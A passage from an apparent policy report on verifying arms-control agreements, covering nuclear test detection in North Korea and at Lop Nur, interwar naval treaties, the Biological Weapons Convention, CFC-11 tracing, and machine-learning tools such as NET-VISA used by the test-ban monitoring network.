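The analysts also used weather records to trace the air's path back from Japan, and found that the North Korean test site was a possible source. This evidence alone could not have identified the site, because reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, and winds from many places pass over Japan. But the seismologists had already supplied a place and a date, and the gas matched both. Nobody knows why the gas came out so late, though workers may have reopened a tunnel.

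North Korea has tested six times. The table gives the approximate magnitude of each explosion and whether anyone found xenon.

| Test | Magnitude | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Found in northern Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None found |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Found in Japan after 55 days, and in smaller amounts in Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | Nothing that analysts could firmly link to the test |
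| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Nothing that analysts could firmly link to the test |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | South Korea reported traces; the network made no firm link |

The seismic stations detected every test, including the first, which probably yielded less than a kiloton. The xenon stations gave good evidence for two tests, and the size of the bomb did not determine which ones. The smallest test leaked xenon, while the largest, probably well over 100 kilotons, left only disputed traces. A country that seals its tunnels well can probably prevent the gas from escaping.

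North Korea also announced all six tests, so they are good evidence that the network can measure a test nobody is trying to hide, but weaker evidence that it can detect a secret one. Detection did not discourage North Korea, which kept testing after the network recorded the first explosion and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

Xenon has also been hard to interpret without a clear seismic signal. In 2012 the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from radioactive traces that North Korea had carried out two tiny tests in the spring of 2010. Three years later Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a very small explosion at the test site on 12 May 2010. Other seismologists re-examined the signal and concluded that it looked more like an earthquake. Seismic and radioactive evidence worked well together in 2013, but the evidence from 2010 was too weak for either kind to resolve doubts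 about the other.

### The Senate's vote and two scientific reports

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 67 votes for ratification. A few days earlier, Spring (1999) had set out the case against it for the Heritage Foundation in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. Spring argued that seismometers could not reliably detect very small underground tests, and that American intelligence agencies had just shown this by failing to decide whether Russia had tested a device that September. Spring also argued that people would treat a lack of evidence as proof that nobody was cheating, and that even a proven breach would go to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any penalty.

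Spring was right that the network would leave the smallest tests in doubt. But in 1999 the senators were judging a plan, since the CTBTO did not certify its first station until 2000. Spring's other main objection was that the United States could not keep its own weapons reliable without testing them, so many opponents would have rejected the treaty even if the network had been perfect.

The US National Academies examined both questions in 2002 and 2012. The first report concluded that the finished network would reliably detect ordinary underground tests of a kiloton or more, but that an experienced country might hide one of up to 1 or 2 kilotons. The second report lowered that limit for most of the northern hemisphere's land, where a country that wanted no more than a 10 per cent chance of detection would have to keep a test below one kiloton, even in a cavity that completely muffled the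 explosion. Both reports also found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if it paid for the necessary science.

Both the instruments and the simulations improved after 1999, which weakened the two main technical arguments against the treaty. The Senate has never voted on it again. A new vote might have gone differently, but President Obama, who supported ratification, never had enough support in the Senate to risk one.

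Russia's decision to withdraw its ratification in 2023 was also political. According to Rombach, Russia did so to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, in the context of the war in Ukraine. It remained a signatory, and its decision did not depend on what the network could detect.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide the test and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the CTBT. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

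Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from Lop Nur had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion, as quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

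Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below about 500 tons, the smallest nuclear test the network can identify. Floyd said that the data alone could not show with confidence what had caused them. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because the network can record signals that are too weak to identify.

The signal was tiny compared with those from past tests at the site. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's ten tests there between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest of those would have produced waves about 140 times as large.

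### What the signal can show

NORSAR found the event in its own analysis. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Comparing the two wave types works better for larger events recorded by many stations. For a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past tests.

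The pair of signals is also ambiguous. Rombach interprets it as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and writes that neither earthquakes nor ordinary mining blasts produce such a pattern. Stone (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, is more cautious and notes that earthquakes can also come in close pairs. Cavities do collapse after tests. The Seismological Society of America reports that seismologists could distinguish North Korea's explosion of September 2017 from the collapse about eight and a half minutes later. A collapse fits less easily with successful decoupling, which leaves the cavity walls unbroken, though a weak roof might still fall.

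Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, although an explosion and the collapse of its cavity should be in the same place. Both are also roughly 100 kilometres from the published position of the 1994 test. Locations based on such weak signals can easily be wrong by that much, so these distances do not rule out a Chinese test, but they make it hard to accept Rombach's statement that the event took place beneath the test site.

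The yield estimates depend on whether a cavity decoupled the explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that a magnitude of 2.75 would mean perhaps tens of tons of TNT without decoupling, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. Rombach starts from an American estimate of 10 tons and multiplies it by 20 to 40, the usual range for hard rock, to get 200 to 400 tons. Rombach then argues that such a large yield points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are smaller. But Rombach gets that yield only by assuming that China used a cavity to hide something, so the yield is not separate evidence that China was hiding something.

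Kitov tried a more sensitive method on three days of data from the network, 21 to 23 June 2020. The method uses the recorded waves of a known event as a template to search for later signals of the same shape. It can lower the detection threshold about tenfold and find signals weaker than the surrounding noise. Using templates from 76 earlier events, Kitov found 30 events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests that many were mine blasts. The standard bulletin had listed only one event in the area in those three days. It occurred an hour and twenty minutes after the disputed signals and was too strong to confuse with them.

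Kitov did not identify any of the 30 as the disputed event, and analysts have not checked the automatic list. The result mainly shows how much activity in the region is too small to appear in the official bulletin. It cannot rule out a test, because the method works best when a template comes from almost the same spot as the event being sought. Kitov seems to have drawn the templates from events since 2003, seven years after China's last declared test. Liang cites a more optimistic assessment in a 2020 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, that templates from known test sites might reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

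Satellite images were also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one group of tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but Lop Nur is large and a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site. Later images show new tunnels, shafts and roads at Lop Nur. China may be preparing nuclear tests, or it may be expanding permitted experiments like those the United States conducts in tunnels in Nevada.

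American agencies may know more than they have published. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, citing *The Washington Post*, reported in March that the agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was evidence beyond the public seismic readings. A small Chinese test is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish one.

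### What China could have gained

China has declared only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 American ones, so it has more to learn from each new explosion. According to the National Academies' 2012 report, as summarized by Liang, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could also work on better designs for the implosion that sets off a bomb. The network's threshold is about 500 tons, so a country could carry out some militarily useful tests below it, even without a cavity to muffle the blast.

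A small test might also have a fairly innocent purpose. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, who said China might be checking that its warheads would not go off in an accident. Rodgers and Bermudez add that a legal experiment may have gone wrong. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. The CTBT still makes no exception for safety tests that start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

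### The inspection nobody could request

If the CTBT had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked for an on-site inspection. The request would have needed votes from 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council. Inspectors could then have arrived within six days of the request, searched for small aftershocks and radioactive gas, and eventually drilled.

This would have been a much better way to settle the question than arguing over one station's recording, but it might not have worked. An inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so inspectors could not have covered both of Floyd's locations at once. The gases they look for, xenon and argon-37, also decay quickly. Argon-37 forms when neutrons from a bomb strike calcium in the rock, and half of it decays in about 35 days. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half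 years after the event, when almost all of both gases would have gone.

The American compliance report of April 2025 did not mention such testing by China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Perhaps analysts recognized the event's importance only later. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped them do so. If the recognition did come late, faster analysis would have been as valuable as a more sensitive seismometer, because inspectors need grounds for a visit while there is still gas to find.

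### American testing plans

The dispute could help end the pause in testing. On 30 October 2025, before the accusation, President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary soon played this down. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that by September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps that year towards a nuclear explosion, although it was probably still exploring its options. Rombach gives the official preparation times as six to ten months for a simple test and two to three years for one with full instruments.

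Meanwhile, on 30 September, the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the country's ability to detect low-yield tests (NNSA 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that Washington attributes to China. Yet in August the United States still owed its contribution to the CTBTO's 2026 budget, according to Rombach.

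American and Chinese officials have also discussed the accusation privately on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by Williams (2026) in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two sides were considering visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Sputnik added that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but that China still refused any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

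In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of the NNSA, proposed that countries observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which could confirm that no self-sustaining chain reaction had taken place. A detector beside the experiment could check the treaty's actual rule, which a distant seismometer cannot do. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four permanent members of the Security Council to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

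As a fallback if Washington insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest permitting very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. That would match the limit to what the network can detect, but it would legalize the tests now in dispute. In November Floyd warned that any return to testing could set off a "domino effect", Sputnik reported.

### How much the network explains

The network cannot have started the pause in testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, years before the network's first station was certified. France and China stopped in 1996, when the treaty was ready but before its network was. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped without signing. Since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested.

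The major powers have reasons besides monitoring not to test. The United States already has more test data than any other country. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that its experts agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. China and Russia might learn more from new tests than the United States would, but testing would give the United States a reason to resume its own. Any government that tested openly would also face protests abroad and perhaps at home.

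The network does help to sustain these reasons. A government that refrains from testing because its rivals do needs to know that they are refraining. For tests above about 500 tons, the network gives it good evidence, which it can share without revealing its own intelligence. Without that evidence, rumours of large secret tests would probably be more common and harder to dismiss. American agencies have their own, more sensitive instruments, so the network probably helps the United States less than it helps the many countries that have none.

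The recent American accusations against China and Russia concern very small tests, as one would expect if the network deters larger ones. But suspicions about small tests also last longest, because nobody can disprove them, so the pattern would look much the same if no one had cheated.

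## Warships, biological weapons and ozone-destroying gases

Instruments shaped the terms of most nuclear agreements but rarely brought them about. Three cases outside nuclear arms control help test whether that pattern is general. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any new instrument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no verification system. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, air samples revealed a serious breach, and the illegal emissions had largely stopped within about two years.

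### Battleships without inspectors

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but neither treaty provided for inspections.

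Governments did not think limits on battleships needed formal verification, because shipyards took years to build a battleship and usually built it in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty advised in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. French officials thought it hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". If a navy had started an illegal battleship, its rivals would have had years to respond.

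Spies could count a rival's ships but couldn't measure their tonnage. The Admiralty accepted that small breaches of the tonnage limits would go unnoticed, because it expected to detect large ones. Italy and Japan built cruisers well above the 10,000 tons allowed. After the limits lapsed, Japan built the battleship Yamato behind screens and kept the true size of its guns secret from the American navy for years. A better way to measure ships could therefore have made the treaties more exact, but the signatories were content without one.

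The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made commercial aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians. Inspectors could have checked such limits. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked, although the Allies had imposed it on a defeated country.

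France insisted on inspections with any new limits on armies or air forces. Britain and the United States did not want inspectors on their own territory, because inspectors could learn things that would harm their security. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and British ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little that promise was worth. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

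This comparison is better in one way than the one between the 1964 missile freeze and SALT I, because the successful and unsuccessful talks took place in the same period and involved many of the same states. But visibility was not the only difference between them. On land, France wanted Germany to stay weaker, and no amount of monitoring could have made that attractive to Germany.

The naval limits restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones, and its decision had nothing to do with detection.

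### Telling weapons from ordinary industry

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe use two variables to try to explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a country makes it, where it is deployed, and how fast it could switch between uses. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon.

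Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products, whereas inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry. High integration therefore makes monitoring more damaging, and low distinguishability means an agreement needs more of it.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of them separately for different periods, which gave 29 cases.

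| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | In both cases |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, artillery, armoured vehicles | In many cases, with remote monitoring or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Production of nuclear material, chemical weapons | In about half, with narrow limits or intrusive inspections |
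| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons | Almost none |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when civilian spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits on anti-satellite weapons. American officials thought a ban would need inspections but were unwilling to expose their own satellites.

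The framework also gives a different account of SALT I. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed these physical differences. If they are right, changes in the rockets deserve some of the credit for SALT I that Coe and Vaynman gave to better satellites.

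Some of the classifications are debatable. Vaynman and Volpe count military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart, although British and American officials between the wars complained that they were not. They describe biological and chemical weapons alike as specialized arms with related civilian technology throughout industry, yet they place chemical technology, which has a treaty with inspections, in the low-integration group and modern biotechnology, which has none, in the dead zone. Biology may be more deeply embedded, but knowing the outcomes may have influenced the classification. They also treat the Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the dead zone, as support for their theory because it is so hard to verify. By that reasoning, neither a failed negotiation nor a weak treaty could count against the theory.

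### A ban that nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States gave up little by signing it, because President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Iraq also hid most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War.

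CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) views the convention more favorably, noting that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared and giving the treaty much of the credit. The treaty may deserve that credit, but armies also had their own reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and can infect their own soldiers.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped. American officials argued that the visits would expose biodefence research and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheater. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, they were objecting to both low distinguishability and high integration.

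A better detector would have answered only part of that complaint. A laboratory can identify a bacterium from its DNA, but the convention allows members to keep dangerous organisms for vaccines and defensive research, and bans only types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Finding anthrax in a vaccine laboratory therefore doesn't by itself show a violation, just as finding uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent doesn't at a plant that makes reactor fuel. Highly enriched uranium is much more suspicious, and making it takes a large plant and a long time. A government could grow bacteria from a tiny sample within days and destroy them before inspectors arrived.

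Some equipment, such as a machine that fills bombs with dried spores, is harder to pass off as peaceful. A device that reported only whether certain organisms were present might also have eased companies' fears about exposing their secrets. But inspectors would still have had to pick the right building out of thousands. To have had a chance of saving the protocol, an instrument would have had to detect what a laboratory's staff intended to do, and no chemical or genetic test can do that.

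### The talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group, which decides by consensus, failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that should have acted on the report, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

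The draft report proposes another working group, open to all members, to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. Even if the report were finished, it would not create a verification system. After more than twenty years, delegates are still discussing how to begin negotiations.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) made some progress in Geneva in August 2026. CBW Events reported that they had agreed on almost all the points that the new group would discuss, and at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft. But the United States questioned the words "legally binding", and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as especially contested. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology,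 while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

The working group's last session opened on 7 December. UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The group's report is due at a review conference in 2027. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

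In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. The United States published no plan for the system, and The Trench reports that American officials barely mentioned verification when they presented the initiative in Geneva that December. Even a working system would not resolve the disputes over export controls and legal form, which are not about detection.

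### How air samples revealed a banned gas

The Montreal Protocol phases out gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. One of them is CFC-11, which manufacturers used in insulating foam. Countries agreed to end its production by 2010, and they report their own production figures to the United Nations. Those figures had been close to zero since 2006.

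CFC-11 still leaks legally from old foam and cooling equipment, which held about 1.4 million tonnes of it in 2008. Scientists therefore had to distinguish new production from these leaks, much as seismologists have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

Estimates of CFC-11 emissions start from the balance between what is emitted and what sunlight destroys in the stratosphere. A molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average, so without emissions the amount in the air would fall by about 1.7 per cent a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what sunlight destroyed. The atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes, which puts emissions at a little over 50,000 tonnes a year.

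The decline slowed by about half after 2012, when it should have sped up as the old foam emptied. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that CFC-11 emissions had risen from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

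Changing winds could have caused some of the slowdown by altering how quickly CFC-11 reached the stratosphere. When Montzka and colleagues simulated the winds in detail, they found the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But winds could not explain all of it, because the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia had also begun to contain extra CFC-11.

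Leaks from old stocks of CFC-11 were an unlikely source, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing buildings could have released more gas, but this should have happened first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

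Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show where the gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, and both recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air arrived from nearby (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019).

Scientists can trace a spike back along the winds, as they did with the xenon from North Korea's 2013 test, but one spike narrows the source only to a broad area. With several years of measurements and many wind directions, a computer can search for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the readings, including those from days without a spike.

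Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. Members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth that the extra gas came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. Nobody could say where the rest came from, partly because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough. A 2019 article in The Conversation called for more stations so that scientists could trace future breaches faster.

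### What ended the emissions

Results published in February 2021 showed that the emissions had fallen as sharply as they had risen. The table gives the emissions in tonnes a year.

| Period | Worldwide emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | about 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 | 69,000 ± 10,000 | about 7,000 more than in 2008–2012 (2014–2017 only) |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

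The wide margins of error on the worldwide totals come largely from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air. This uncertainty affects all years alike, so scientists know the changes in emissions more precisely than the totals. Worldwide emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, between 2018 and 2019 alone. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (plus or minus 30 percentage points) of the fall from the 2014–2017 average. The fall came before the pandemic, so factory closures in 2020 cannot explain it.

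The measurements showed that someone was breaking the ban, traced much of the gas to a few provinces, and later confirmed that emissions had dropped, but they did not identify any factory. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that Rigby and colleagues could not tell which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and *The New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

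Stopping the production was up to governments. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019, announced stricter enforcement and closed some illegal plants. Its inspectors found much less production than the air samples implied. They may have missed most of it, or producers may have shut down once the world was looking for them. The difference between the hemispheres began to shrink around the middle of 2018, soon after the first results appeared and before most of the inspections. That favours the explanation that producers had already shut down, although shifting winds make the timing uncertain.

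Chinese enforcement very probably caused much of the drop in emissions, but it is unlikely to have come so soon without the measurements. China also had less reason to resist than a government accused of hiding weapons, because private companies had apparently broken the rules and closing them took away no military advantage. The monitoring stations were in other countries, so they worked without China having to let anyone in.

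Detection was still slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, but the rise became public only in 2018. By then manufacturers had probably put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 into foam and other products, which will leak it for decades.

### When an instrument matters

Rivals do not need a new instrument when ordinary observation reveals a serious breach in time to respond. Ordinary observation was enough for battleships, but not for the tonnage of a cruiser. The need for an instrument also depends on what the parties will overlook, and the naval powers overlooked a good deal.

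Detection equipment is not enough when the banned activity looks the same as a permitted one, or when the state that controls the site does not want to stop. Biological weapons present the first problem and often the second. More sensitive equipment may even make verification harder, because it would find more harmless organisms in legitimate laboratories.

Instruments came closest to being decisive in the CFC-11 case. The gas escaped across borders, few legal sources could explain the increase, and a government that could stop the production was willing to do so. The satellites that found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk also produced clear evidence, but Moscow took six years to admit the breach.

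The nuclear record therefore probably makes instruments look more useful than they would be for verifying other agreements. Few other weapons are as easy to monitor as nuclear ones. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, enriched uranium leaves dust with a distinctive ratio of isotopes, and inspectors can visit a nuclear plant without learning much about the rest of a country's industry.

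## AI in monitoring instruments, and the monitoring of AI

Software that learns from data can help people find and interpret the physical traces of nuclear activity. The test-ban organization in Vienna already uses such software to detect seismic events. States might now also agree to limit AI itself. Training a large AI model produces no seismic waves or radioactive isotopes, so engineers would have to develop many of the instruments for checking such a limit.

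### How NET-VISA finds seismic events

The test-ban monitoring network picks up many thousands of signals a day, which software groups into events. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) reported in *NET-VISA* that the software then in use missed nearly a third of the seismic events that mattered, and that about half of the events it listed were not real.

NET-VISA, the replacement they proposed, uses Bayesian inference. It combines how likely an explanation was before the data came in with how well that explanation predicts the data:

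P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

Here X is a possible set of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude, and Y is everything the stations detected. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". NET-VISA searches for the X that makes the right-hand side largest.

P(X) is based mostly on past earthquakes. It assumes a rate of about 4.6 events an hour worldwide, with events becoming a tenth as frequent for each whole step up in magnitude, and it puts most of the probability where earthquakes have happened before. But a state might test a bomb where earthquakes are rare, so Arora and colleagues spread one-thousandth of the probability evenly over the Earth.

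P(Y | X) describes what the stations should detect if those events took place. For each station and type of wave, the model uses the event's magnitude, depth and distance to estimate the chance of detection. It also estimates when the wave should arrive, from which direction and how strongly. Finally, it estimates how often noise sets off the station's detector; as many as 90 per cent of detections are false.

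A station that detects nothing also provides evidence. If a sensitive station close to a supposed event detected nothing, the event probably did not happen. The older software ignored this evidence.

The program cannot try every possible set of events, so it starts by proposing events that would explain individual signals. It then repeatedly adjusts the events' times and places and reassigns signals between them. Finally, it deletes any event that explains its signals less well than noise would.

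### What the tests found

Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of data and tested it on seven other days, for which analysts had confirmed 832 events. The table shows the share of these events that each program found.

| Magnitude | Events | Older software | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
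| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

Missed events fell by roughly 60 per cent, from about 252 to 96, with no increase in false ones. The improvement was greatest for small events, which are the hardest to monitor. NET-VISA's locations were hardly more accurate, with an average error of 97 kilometres instead of 99.

The test may have understated the improvement. Analysts had built their list by correcting the older program's results, so if NET-VISA found a real event that both had missed, the test counted it as a false alarm. Arora and colleagues also used an American list based on many more stations. Of 132 events in the continental United States, the Vienna analysts had found 4 and NET-VISA found 19.

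The gain has been more modest in daily use. Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed the older program's list first and then looked at extra events from NET-VISA. Over the next 1,200 days they confirmed 4.6 per cent more events than before, or about seven more a day. They had already been finding many of the missing events by hand, so part of the benefit is probably that they search less.

In 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed to make NET-VISA's list the starting point for the analysts' review, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The approved version bases its expectations on a long period of past data instead of updating them every week. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes using five to ten years of records for this, to make the results more consistent.

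The approval came 16 years after the project began. Allison and Herzog warn that monitoring agencies may leave promising algorithms unused for years because of slow validation, commercial secrecy and worries about sovereignty. NET-VISA was in partial use for much of that time, but its history supports their point. The older software had detected every North Korean test, so the organization had good reason to be careful about replacing it.

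One worry was that a program that gives more weight to events where earthquakes are common might miss a bomb set off elsewhere. This is not a problem for large explosions. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5 on NET-VISA's logarithmic scale, even after losing 12.7 points for its unusual location. But a weak event near New Zealand, which NET-VISA matched to signals from just three stations, scored only 16. With so little evidence, an unusual location could determine whether an event is kept or deleted.

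### Telling explosions from earthquakes

NET-VISA finds events but does not determine what caused them. In the Lop Nur dispute, the network had recorded the two signals of June 2020, but identifying them was difficult.

Seismologists have traditionally told explosions from earthquakes by comparing the strengths of different waves. Deep learning instead trains a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to find its own patterns in recordings that people have labelled. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested this on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. When the best network labelled an event an explosion, it was right 98 per cent of the time, and it recognized 93 per cent of the explosions. For earthquakes the figures were 96 and 95 per cent. A second network did about as well overall but more often confused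 explosions with surface events, such as landslides.

These are good results, but they come from a region with many nearby stations. The networks' confidence was much lower when signals were weak or had travelled more than 60 kilometres. The station in Kazakhstan that recorded the disputed Chinese event was about 12 times that distance from Lop Nur.

Even a classifier with a small error rate would raise many false alarms, because almost every event is an earthquake. The Vienna analysts confirm 832 events a week, or about 43,000 a year. If the classifier mistook 1 per cent of them for explosions, it would raise about 430 false alarms a year. It could help analysts decide what to examine first, but its label alone would be poor grounds for accusing a government.

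Nuclear explosions are also rare, which makes it hard to train a neural network to recognize them. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) included them as one of seven categories, alongside chemical explosions, collapses and several kinds of earthquake. But the CTBTO's certified monitoring network has recorded only North Korea's six tests. A program trained mainly on other explosions may not work as well on a nuclear test in different rock. According to Allison and Herzog, the CTBTO already uses machine learning to help separate tests from earthquakes, using seismic, sound and radioactivity readings.

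### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A treaty that limited warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that an object was a real warhead. A detector that could do this might also reveal how the warhead works. The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty avoided this problem by measuring very little.

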